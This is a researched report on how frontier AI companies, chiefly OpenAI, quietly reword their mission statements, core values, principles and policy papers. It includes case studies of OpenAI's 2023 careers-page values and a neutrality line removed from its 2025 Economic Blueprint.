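# Unannounced changes to mission statements and stated values at frontier AI developers

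## Where AI companies state their purpose, and what counts as a quiet change

OpenAI described its mission in its US tax return for 2023 as building general-purpose artificial intelligence "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it cut the passage to one sentence, which gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

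In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) traced that edit and several earlier ones by comparing nine years of returns. Other leading AI developers have also reworded public statements of their purpose without drawing attention to it. The best documented cases concern OpenAI, Google, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and xAI (the maker of Grok, founded by Elon Musk). These are frontier developers, meaning they build some of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of the wording at issue comes from mission statements, which briefly say what a company exists to do, and core values, which are the qualities a company says it wants in its staff and its work.

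Such texts matter more at AI developers than at most companies because AI developers have used them to make promises about safety, about weapons and about who will benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, was the first to notice that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that Ebrahim worries boards are hard to hold to account for safety when the mission leaves it out. One could reply that a company pays nothing to write such language, so we learn little from its removal. Which view is right may well vary by case, and it depends partly on the kind of text.

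### Five kinds of text

Job applicants and staff are the main readers of a careers page. OpenAI's lists five core values, with a few lines under each, above the employee benefits. OpenAI's *Core values* has no date and no note of earlier versions. A company can rewrite a page like this at any time without telling anyone.

A principles document, which sets out what a company will and won't do, has a wider readership of customers, governments, reporters and the company's own engineers. Google's AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter are examples. The company's leadership can replace such a document at will. It usually announces the new one because it wants people to read it, but it has no general duty to say what happened to the old one. After OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, reporters had to work out the differences. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s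 what’s changing*, concluded that AGI concerned the company less than it had almost a decade earlier.

Companies write policy papers, such as OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025, to argue to legislators and officials for the rules or spending they want. They usually post these papers as files on their websites, and they can replace a file without notifying people who downloaded the earlier version.

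Safety frameworks, in which developers set risk thresholds for their models and the precautions that go with them, are related to statements of mission and values but are more heavily regulated. As Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice puts similar obligations on its signatories. These duties apply only to the framework, so they do not cover a developer's changes to its core values.

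The tax return is more formal. US nonprofits file Form 990 every year, and OpenAI is the only one of the four developers to state a mission there, through its nonprofit. The US tax agency, the IRS, tells filers to give the mission as it appears in their mission statement or as their governing body otherwise adopted it, and to enter "None" if it has adopted none. So, at least formally, the board decides the wording. Willison points out that the IRS can also use the statement to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

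Whether a nonprofit must report a change to the wording of its mission depends on where the mission is written down. It has to report significant changes to its founding document or bylaws, and the IRS lists a change of mission as an example. It does not have to report changes to policies outside those documents, even if the board made them by formal resolution. On a plain reading, a board that rewords a mission statement found in neither document has no change to declare, and the new wording just appears in that year's return.

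According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, a nonprofit must keep each return open to public inspection for three years. The news organisation ProPublica hosts OpenAI's returns online, but they come out late, and the return for 2024 did not appear until November 2025.

The certificate of incorporation is the legal document, filed with a US state, that creates a company and can state its purpose. Its readers are mostly investors, lawyers and judges. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Amendment of certificate of incorporation after receipt of payment for stock* (2024) lets a corporation amend its certificate "from time to time". Ordinarily the board proposes the amendment, stockholders vote on it and the company files it with the state. A wholly secret edit is therefore close to impossible,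 but the company doesn't have to issue a press release and few outsiders check the filings. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose certificates name a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' interests. Under the Delaware Code, such a company must also give its stockholders a statement about that benefit at least every two years.

### OpenAI's structure

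OpenAI has produced all five kinds of text because of its unusual legal history. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, with a cap on what investors could earn, to "rapidly increase investments in compute and talent", as Analytics India Magazine quotes the company. The nonprofit's board oversaw that arm. Late in 2024 OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new funding, which according to Gioino would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure. In October 2025 it split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. "OpenAI's mission" can therefore mean the wording in the nonprofit's tax return, in the Group's certificate or on the website, and these may differ.

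### Three degrees of disclosure

A quiet change is an edit to a public text that a company makes without an announcement, a dated note or a list of what changed. A good example is OpenAI's careers page in the autumn of 2023. *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the company had replaced its six listed values with five different ones. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

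In a partly disclosed change, the company announces a new text but does not name the commitments it has dropped. Google's February 2025 revision of its AI Principles is an example. According to TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, Google removed a section titled "applications we will not pursue", and Bloomberg noticed the removal. When TechCrunch asked Google for comment, the company pointed to a new blog post on responsible AI.

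When a company lists a change openly, it explains what is different. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public log explaining updates to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

How openly a company makes a change has little to do with how much the change matters. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the core commitment of that policy, a promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It published the new version under a new number, and Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, publicly explained the reasons. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky wrote that the old framework had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities. Readers can evaluate that argument, which they cannot do after a quiet change, when there are no stated reasons and often no exact date.

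Some cases are hard to categorize. A tax return is a public filing that the law requires, so a new mission statement in one is hardly hidden. But OpenAI's returns give only the current wording, so someone who reads only one year's return will not learn that the previous year's wording was different.

### How outsiders find an edit

Most discoveries rest on snapshots, dated copies of web pages kept by an archive such as the Internet Archive. The change must have happened between the last snapshot with the old wording and the first with the new. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* used archived copies to place the edit to OpenAI's core values between 25 September and 16 October 2023. Dated news reports can also help date a change, and an article by Matsakis describing the new list on 12 October narrows the window to 17 days. Neither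 snapshots nor news reports show who made the edit or why, or whether other versions appeared in between.

Several organisations now make these comparisons routinely. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, runs a dashboard, Watchtower, where it records changes to AI companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. The group also noticed Google rewording the web page of its Responsible AI team in early 2025. It is not neutral, since it said in its launch post that it uses "public advocacy to incentivize stronger self-governance" among AI companies, and in its first big campaign it pressed the start-up Cognition to publish a safety policy. Its interpretations need more caution than the before-and-after texts it finds, which anyone can check against an archive.

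Open Terms Archive keeps a record of 56 documents from 12 generative AI services, which it has checked twice a day since 11 November 2025. However, it tracks the policies that govern how people use the products, which do not include careers pages. Finding changes to mission statements and core values still depends a good deal on someone happening to look, and people look hardest at famous companies and at words they already care about, so the known cases are probably not a fair sample of the edits these companies make.

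### Four explanations

People can agree on which words changed and still disagree about what the change means. Ebrahim takes the new mission in OpenAI's tax return as an explicit signal that profit now ranks above the safety of its products. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". A case like this has at least four possible explanations, and testing them requires different evidence.

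The company's priorities may have changed. If so, its conduct should change in the same direction as its wording, at about the same time or soon after. It would shift money and staff, or take on work that the old wording would have ruled out. Such work is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the deleted words had constrained the company. Testimony from insiders also helps. If the company goes on behaving exactly as before, this explanation has little support, although a new priority can take a year or more to affect conduct.

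A company may also edit its text to match a change it has already made. In February 2025 Google dropped some of its diversity hiring targets, a decision it set out in an email, as Liedtke (2025) reported in *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*. The Midas Project discovered the changes to the Responsible AI page after that. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team’s mission statement, removing equity focus* describes how Google had replaced terms such as "underrepresented groups" with more neutral language. Such edits do tell us something about a company's priorities, but someone who saw only the web page would date the shift too late.

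A company may also fit its wording to an audience or a political moment while its work stays much the same. In October 2026 Salesforce, a business software company, renamed its AIForce platform SIForce. *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push* (Stan, 2026) links the new name to President Trump's preference for the label "super intelligence", which Musk had already adopted. Salesforce's chief executive made the change openly, so it was not a quiet one, but it shows two signs that a company is responding to the political moment: an outside event shortly before the edit, and similar edits at other companies that share no strategy. Comparing a company's texts for different readers on the same date also helps. If the company softens a phrase in a paper for officials but keeps it on its careers page, the audience is the more likely reason.

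This explanation often overlaps with the others. Digital Watch discusses Google's edit alongside cutbacks in diversity programmes at Amazon and Meta under pressure from the Trump administration, and suggests that federal contracts could be an influence. A company that ends a programme to keep its government customers, and then edits its website to match, has changed its priorities, updated outdated text and responded to politics.

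The remaining possibility is that somebody removed a commitment by accident while reorganising a website, shortening a document or merging two pages. In that case, the company will usually have kept the commitment somewhere else or will put it back once people complain. In March 2025 outsiders noticed that commitments Anthropic had made to the White House were missing from its Transparency Hub, a page where it reports how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, replied that the removal "isn’t a change in substance", that Anthropic still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix. Any company could say a deletion changed nothing of substance, but outsiders can check later snapshots of the page for the promised fix.

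## OpenAI's core values on its careers page, 2023

Until the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's careers page listed six core values: Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative and Growth-oriented. By 12 October the company had replaced them with five: AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit. The Independent summed this up in its headline as a move from "thoughtful" to "scrappy". That fairly describes the change in names, but OpenAI also explained each value in a few lines, and those explanations changed less than the names in some places and more in others.

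The table pairs each old value with the new one that most resembles it. The old wording comes from the Internet Archive's 18 March copy of OpenAI's careers page, *Join us in shaping the future of technology* (2023). The new wording comes from the *Core values* text that replaced it.

| Old value | Nearest new value |
|---|---|
| Collaborative: "Our biggest advances grow from work done across multiple teams." | Team spirit: advances "come from effective collaboration in and across teams". "Nothing is someone else's problem", and although teams differ in their identities and priorities, their goals "have to remain perfectly aligned". |
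| Unpretentious: staff are "not deterred by the 'boring work'" and feel no need "to prove we have the best ideas". | Intense and scrappy: exceptional things take "hard work (often on unglamorous stuff) and urgency", and everything OpenAI chooses to do is important. Staff should "be unpretentious and do what works" and look for the best ideas "wherever they come from". |
| Impact-driven: "a company of builders who care deeply about real-world implications and applications". | Make something people love: OpenAI's products and technology should have "a transformatively positive effect on people's lives". |
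| Audacious: "We make bold bets and aren't afraid to go against established norms." | Scale (a loose match): scale is "magic" in models, systems, staff, processes and ambitions, so "when in doubt, scale it up". |
| Thoughtful: "We thoroughly consider the consequences of our work and welcome diversity of thought." | None |
| Growth-oriented: belief in "the power of feedback" and in "a mindset of continuous learning and growth". | None |
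| None | AGI focus: OpenAI is "committed to building safe, beneficial AGI" with "a massive positive impact on humanity's future", and "anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope". |

### What survived

OpenAI clearly kept the idea of collaboration and part of the sentence that explained it, although The Independent counted "collaborative" among the words the company had replaced. "Unpretentious" moved from a heading into the text under "Intense and scrappy", as Business2Community noticed when it compared the lists value by value. OpenAI had previously expected staff to be willing to do dull work, and now it also expected them to work hard and urgently at it.

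"Impact-driven" and "Make something people love" correspond less closely. Business2Community interprets the change as a shift from a fairly objective measure of impact to one that depends on how users feel. The new text also drops the word "implications." It does call for a positive effect on people's lives, but the old wording better covered products that people love but that harm third parties.

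Business2Community also matches "Growth-oriented" with "Scale", but the similarity is mostly in the wording. "Growth-oriented" was about people learning from feedback, while "Scale" is about making things bigger.

The most important value OpenAI removed is "Thoughtful." In the new list, OpenAI doesn't ask employees to think through the consequences of their work, and "When in doubt, scale it up" is close to the opposite advice. Business2Community calls that line risky in a field that needs precision. It also finds traces of "Thoughtful" in the commitment to safe AGI, but that commitment is about the eventual technology rather than how each employee works.

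The most quotable sentence in the new list, about what is "out of scope", sounds harsher alone than in context. Matsakis quoted it without the sentence before it, which gives the aim as "safe, beneficial AGI". On a plain reading, then, safety research is in scope and an unsafe shortcut to AGI is not. The Independent and Al-Sibai (2023), in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, printed both sentences, but neither headline mentioned safety.

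### Dating the edit

OpenAI changed the list of core values on its careers page in the 17 days between 25 September 2023, when an archived snapshot showed the old list, and 12 October, when Matsakis described the new one in Semafor. The Independent gives a window four days longer because it relied only on the archive. Al-Sibai dates the old snapshot to 21 September, citing Semafor, but Semafor and Business2Community both give 25 September, so the earlier date is probably a mistake.

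It is less clear who noticed first. The Independent credits Business Insider, while Al-Sibai credits Semafor.

OpenAI gave no public explanation that these outlets could print. The Independent asked whether the new values signalled a shift in the company's direction, and Al-Sibai asked what OpenAI now meant by AGI. The second question was reasonable, since AGI was the subject of the company's first core value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also described AGI in quite different ways that year. In February 2023 he described it as "systems that are generally smarter than humans", but in an interview published that September he compared it to a median human one could hire as a co-worker.

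Commentators offered their own interpretations. Matsakis saw a greater emphasis on AGI. Business2Community inferred urgency, perhaps a wish to be first, though it also thought OpenAI was trying to balance speed with care. Al-Sibai was the most dismissive, calling the list "corporate blather" and asking whether values that a company can replace so easily were ever core, but also thought the new list revealed a single-minded focus on AGI. It is hard to hold both of these views fully, because empty words can't tell us much about the company's plans.

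### A new goal, or new demands on staff?

OpenAI had already declared AGI as a goal in its 2018 Charter, and AGI had appeared on the careers page before. In the copy of 31 October 2022, OpenAI (2022) gave its mission as "to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) which benefits all of humanity", directly above the six old values. By 14 January 2023 OpenAI had removed that sentence and was inviting applicants to help it create "safe and beneficial AI". Al-Sibai is right that AGI had not been on the list of values, but the autumn edit returned it to a page that had featured it less than a year earlier.

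OpenAI also reworded the old values between January and March 2023, shortening "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven" to "Impact-driven" and changing "heterogeneity of thought" to "diversity of thought" and "big bets" to "bold bets". These edits are minor, but they show that OpenAI revised the page at least three times in under a year, and only the third revision made the news.

OpenAI did change what it asked of its staff in the autumn. Its old list of values asked employees to be audacious, thoughtful and collaborative, which they could be on almost any project. The new list required them to work with intensity on projects that contributed to AGI.

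Accident is the easiest of the four possible explanations to rule out, because OpenAI renamed every value, rewrote every explanation, and didn't restore the old list after the press coverage. Still, OpenAI may not have set out to remove "Thoughtful" in particular. A word's absence from a completely replaced list is weaker evidence of intent than the deletion of that word alone would be.

If OpenAI's priorities had changed, the "out of scope" rule should have led it to turn down work it would once have taken on. The best available testimony is mixed and comes from an interested party. Simo wrote the essay *Joining OpenAI at 10* in December 2025, four months into an executive job building up OpenAI's product business. It says that staff often debate whether even a widely successful product would distract from the mission, and that products are steps towards AGI and not the goal. That seems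 consistent with the 2023 rule, but the same essay describes a video app, a personal shopping agent and 800 million weekly users. Nearly any popular product brings in money or experience that could help to build AGI, so the rule may exclude very little. Simo also joined too late to say why OpenAI changed the list in 2023.

OpenAI more likely updated the page to match how it already worked. Simo recalls that the company pursued scale when many people expected models to hit hard limits quickly, which suggests that "Scale" described an established habit. "Make something people love" also suits a company that had launched ChatGPT the previous November and suddenly had a mass audience. If so, OpenAI turned to scale and consumer products before it edited the page.

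If OpenAI fitted the words to an audience, the obvious one is job applicants. "Intense and scrappy" discourages people who want a quiet job and may attract people who don't. The Independent placed the edit in an industry-wide push towards AGI. That push would have given OpenAI a reason to advertise its focus, but it was too gradual to explain an edit in one particular fortnight. None of the coverage identifies a specific outside event or similar edits by rival companies.

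OpenAI's other advice to applicants suggests that the dropped values remained part of hiring. Its undated *Interview guide* says the company cares about collaboration, effective communication and "openness to feedback", the last of which used to come under "Growth-oriented". A July 2025 advice sheet from OpenAI's recruiting team (OpenAI, 2025) says the company pushes people to "explore, experiment, and grow daily". It also recommends long-term solutions over quick fixes, which fits poorly with the newer value of being "scrappy".

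The 2023 edit is decent evidence of the working culture OpenAI wanted or already had, but weak evidence of a new corporate goal. OpenAI's removal of the line about consequences deserves the most concern, though there is no testimony about why it did so.

### Later versions

OpenAI has since replaced the 2023 list as well. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page* preserves a copy of the careers page from 20 March 2026, which lists four values and four "operating principles" meant to guide how staff work together.

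The first value is "Humanity first", under which OpenAI says it builds AI "to elevate humanity". Under "Act with humility", it asks staff to "recognize the limits of our own knowledge" and to stay open to being wrong. OpenAI connects this to releasing models in stages and feeding what it learns back into research. Under "Feel the AGI", it describes a technology with "potential for upside and downside" that requires rigour, imagination and "a deep sense of responsibility". Simo says "feeling the AGI" is a common phrase inside the company. The fourth value, "Ship joy", is about products that "can transform how people live their lives".

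The operating principles are closer to the 2023 list in tone. Under "Find a way", OpenAI says that individuals and teams have freedom over their approach and that ideas can come from anyone, whatever their title. "Creativity over control" means favoring creative solutions, "even if sometimes imperfect", over rigidity. "Update quickly" means starting with a hypothesis and changing course as you learn more. Under "Intense focus", OpenAI describes its staff as hard workers and calls their intensity and resilience "pivotal to the mission".

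OpenAI has removed several things that commentators disliked in 2023, including the "out of scope" rule and the instruction to scale up when in doubt. The value about humility again includes something like "Thoughtful", and "Update quickly" covers part of what "Growth-oriented" did. The text under "Feel the AGI" mentions "risks", a word that appeared in neither of the 2023 lists. Teamwork, which survived the 2023 edit, no longer has its own heading. The phrase "safe, beneficial" has moved from the values to the page title, where it describes "AI systems" instead of AGI.

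This revision is much harder to date than the one in 2023. The best clue is *Shape how productivity and creativity merge with AI*, a draft careers page from another company, Recommend. A copy stored on 18 July 2025 reproduces OpenAI's newer values word for word, along with a stray line reading "Test adding new paragraph". If the storage date is right, OpenAI must have published those values by then. Recommend's version lacks "Intense focus", so either OpenAI added that principle later or Recommend left it out. The window for the main revision is thus about 21 months, from October 2023 to July 2025, compared with 17 days for the earlier one.

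OpenAI does not appear to have announced the newer list. Even the University of Miami's *Get a job at OpenAI*, a guide for applicants dated 5 August 2025, presented the 2023 values as current. The 2023 change, also made quietly, drew several articles within days because it seemed to downgrade caution, but the press seems to have missed the later change that restored some of it. People who know only about the 2023 change will have a one-sided picture of how OpenAI's stated values have moved.

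In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI committed to "be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The careers page also calls half of its list "operating principles", but the pledge appears in a document about the company's conduct in the world. It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply it to a list for staff, and the next edit to the careers page will be an easy test.

In October 2026, OpenAI began piloting a "mission interview" for candidates in marketing and human resources (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*). An interviewer from a different team asks how the candidate would contribute to the mission, and assesses their judgment and ability to weigh trade-offs. OpenAI had roughly 8,000 employees by then and wanted a consistent measure across teams. Amazon and Meta have comparable interviews, so the format is weak evidence of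 OpenAI's priorities, but the criteria are more informative. A representative told Forlini that there is no right answer and that the company welcomes scepticism, disagreement and intellectual diversity, which is close to the "diversity of thought" that OpenAI cut from its careers page in 2023.

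## "Politically unbiased" in OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, January 2025

In an early draft of its Economic Blueprint, a set of proposals for US policy on AI, OpenAI wrote that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default". OpenAI cut those words from the version it published on its website on 13 January 2025.

Nover (2025) noted that OpenAI issued the 15-page document in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, shortly before Donald Trump's return to office on 20 January. OpenAI was mainly addressing federal policymakers. In the published text, *AI in America*, it asks for national rules in place of a patchwork of state ones. Developers that volunteered to test their models with the government would be exempt from state regulation of the same risks. OpenAI also wants faster permits for energy projects, federal money for power lines, and assurance that models can learn from publicly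 available information. It warns that otherwise an estimated $175 billion of investment will flow to projects backed by China.

The foreword, signed by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial intelligence benefits everyone". The usual wording refers to artificial general intelligence and all of humanity. Without "general", the mission covers existing products, and Lehane goes on to mention the 300 million people using them. This wording suited readers who were thinking about jobs and investment, and OpenAI may well have chosen it for that reason.

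### Was the line ever public?

On Friday 10 January, a reporter from The Information asked Lehane whether OpenAI would follow Meta, which had just relaxed its content moderation. Lehane pointed to a section of the Blueprint, which OpenAI had not yet released, on letting users personalise their AI tools. The Information's article quoted the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from the proposal. On Tuesday 14 January, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had quietly removed the line.

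Accounts differ slightly on which document OpenAI removed the phrase from. Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), a wire story based on TechCrunch's report, describes the Blueprint as a "recently published" document and the text that appeared on Monday as a "new draft", which suggests that an earlier version was already on the website. But OpenAI (2025) announced the Blueprint on a web page dated Monday, saying it was releasing the document "today". The Information also puts the public release on Monday morning. On that timeline, the text Lehane discussed on Friday was an advance copy.

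Other sources support this but don't settle it. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the Blueprint, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), that also lacks the line, but its date of 13 January may refer to the document rather than the copy. The blogger Mowshowitz went through the proposals on user preferences one by one that week in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint* and didn't mention neutrality. OpenAI could still have posted the older text on Monday morning and replaced it within hours. The Information's article, which describes the Monday release as having already happened, quotes the old wording as if it were current. Its reporter may have seen a short-lived public version or may have been working from the advance copy.

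OpenAI probably cut the line before it published anything. If so, "removed" fairly describes what happened to the draft, but it would be misleading to suggest that OpenAI withdrew a public promise. This is also a borderline case of a quiet change, since the edited text may never have been public. The draft still matters because OpenAI's head of global affairs was pointing a reporter to that part of it three days before publication. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have disputed making the edit, since a spokesperson gave a reason for it.

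OpenAI added a dated note to the Blueprint's web page on 20 February 2025, saying that it had included new proposals on workforce development. The page has no note about the neutrality line, which may never have appeared on the site. If the line was there for a few hours, OpenAI deleted it without recording the change.

### What stayed in the list

The published Blueprint makes three proposals under the heading "On preferences". OpenAI wants people to be able to tailor AI tools to their own tastes and to have a say in what happens to their data. It also wants government and industry to fund programmes that teach people how to choose their settings. "In exchange for having so much freedom", the Blueprint says, users should be responsible for the effects of how they work and create with AI.

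According to The Information, the draft called for models to be politically neutral by default, while letting users choose a partisan one. In the published version, OpenAI kept the choice but dropped the neutral default. Every proposal left in the list concerns what users may do, what they should learn or what they should be responsible for, and none concerns a model's default political slant.

Lehane had told The Information that AI is "closer to a Spotify than social media" because people can pick the music they want to hear, a comparison that fits the published list rather well. Lehane also said that OpenAI tries to make its systems neutral and to remove as much bias as possible, "but there's a subjective nature to that". So OpenAI was still describing neutrality as an aim on the Friday, but was already hedging about whether anyone could define it.

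### "Streamline"

OpenAI's spokesperson said the edit was part of an effort to "streamline" the document, and that other OpenAI texts, including the Model Spec, "make the point on objectivity". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

The claim about length is not very convincing. The published Blueprint gives the $175 billion figure twice, calls itself a "living document" twice, and twice promises a future in which everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now. It also spends several paragraphs on the early history of the car, including a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a red flag. Trimming this material would have saved more space than cutting an eight-word line. The Information quotes the draft as saying that users should choose preferences "to personalize their AI tools", while the published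 text has "their tools", which is slight evidence that OpenAI was tidying the whole passage. But the difference could just as easily be a misquotation.

The claim about the Model Spec is better supported. The version in force that January was the first, from May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Defaults apply unless something overrides them, so this is close to what the deleted line proposed.

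The two commitments differ, however. OpenAI published the 2024 text, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, as a first draft for the people who produce its training data, and noted that it had not yet used the document in that form. The Spec also covers only OpenAI's own models, while the Blueprint line was about AI models in general and appeared in a paper recommending policy to the federal government. A company might be willing to hold its own chatbot to a standard of neutrality but reluctant to suggest that standard to Congress, which could then decide what neutral means and enforce it. That would be a sensible reason to cut the line while keeping the rule in the Spec, but OpenAI has not given this reason, and the spokesperson's answer doesn't address the difference.

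### The politics of that week

Several of Trump's allies had accused AI chatbots of censoring conservative views. Xinhua names Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's pick to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy. Sacks had singled out ChatGPT, calling it "programmed to be woke" and untruthful about politically sensitive topics. Meta had loosened its moderation the week before, and OpenAI and Google both changed their wording on diversity in the following weeks.

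The Blueprint was a political document. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI*, a policy group's commentary, calls it "one part policy and two parts politics". Mowshowitz agreed with most of the proposals but found the rhetoric so cynical that it was painful to read. OpenAI probably considered how the new administration would take a sentence about political bias.

Political pressure could have led OpenAI either to keep the "politically unbiased" line or to cut it, so the deletion alone is poor evidence of what the pressure did. If OpenAI wanted to please people who thought ChatGPT leaned left, deleting the promise of neutrality they were asking for was an odd way to do it. But a company under attack for bias might not want to raise the subject at all, and Sacks could have measured ChatGPT against a public promise to be "politically unbiased".

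The edit seems unlikely to have been an accident, since OpenAI defended it and did not reverse it. Five weeks after the press coverage, the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) still had the same three proposals under "On preferences". OpenAI added material on education to that edition and could have restored the line at the same time.

### What OpenAI did about neutrality afterwards

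OpenAI's later rules for its models became more detailed on political neutrality, not looser, which suggests that the company had not stopped caring about it. In February 2025 it published a new Model Spec with a section called "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should default to objectivity. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sorted the rules by who can override them. "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion are both user-level, which means that users can ask for something else. OpenAI also told its models not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, and users cannot override that rule.

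Within about a month of cutting one line on neutrality from a policy paper, OpenAI published much more on the same subject in the document its spokesperson had pointed to. This is the best evidence against a change of priorities in January.

Some people suspected a political motive here too. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who had not yet read the new Spec in full but "would not be shocked" to find some "trying to impress the new administration" in its timing or framing. OpenAI denied a political motive and cited a "long-held belief in open discussion". OpenAI therefore faced questions about politics both when it deleted a commitment to neutrality in January and when it expanded one in February. Both suspicions could be correct, but an explanation that fits opposite changes needs further evidence, such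 as internal messages or testimony from the people who made the edits, and neither has come out.

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order on the AI that the federal government buys. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". This gave developers that wanted government business a clearer commercial reason to show that their models were neutral. It also involved the government in the question of what counts as neutral.

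### Measuring political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an October 2025 report on a test of its own models, opens with the sentence "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." That is stronger than the line OpenAI had cut nine months earlier, which said only that models should aim to be unbiased by default.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged, with one liberal and one conservative question in each pair. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control".

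OpenAI then used its GPT-5 thinking model to grade the answers for five kinds of bias. Each answer got an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalised | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | Giving a political opinion as the model's own | Among the three most common |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for one side | Among the three most common |
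| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political slant | Among the three most common |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement | Rare |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Rare |

The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Zero is not a realistic baseline for judging these small scores, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above it.

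Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This gives limited support to the complaint that ChatGPT leans left. It suggests that the models were more likely to agree with a charged liberal question than with a charged conservative one, but it does not show that they gave liberal answers to neutral questions.

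OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics, as OpenAI partly acknowledges, and the company doesn't say what share of the conversations were political. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in a thousand were, it would be 10%. The rate among political answers is more useful to someone worried about ChatGPT's influence on voters.

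The design has other weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the questions, scoring rules and sample answers, and GPT-5 thinking graded the answers while also being one of the models tested. OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce its own slant. It built the test around US English, though it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that none of the five measures checks whether an answer is accurate. A model could therefore score well with polite, balanced answers that are wrong. Someone must also decide which views are "legitimate" enough to cover, which is the subjectivity Lehane had conceded in January.

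Even so, OpenAI says the test took months of work, and it published enough about the method for outsiders to criticise it. A company that had given up on neutrality would have had little reason to do this unless a customer required it. The US government, a very large customer, did so after its July 2025 executive order. The test is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's own priorities than the February Spec, which came before the order.

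### The current rule

OpenAI has relied more on the Model Spec since its spokesperson pointed to it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Political neutrality is not one of the five, but OpenAI kept it as a default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can take a side when asked, and should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that the model should not adopt a viewpoint based on a guess about the user's preference.

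This is nearly the same as the arrangement in the draft Blueprint, where models were neutral unless the user chose otherwise. The rule about guessing makes the new version slightly stricter, and that rule matters more now that ChatGPT can draw on a person's past conversations. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so this describes how it wants them to behave.

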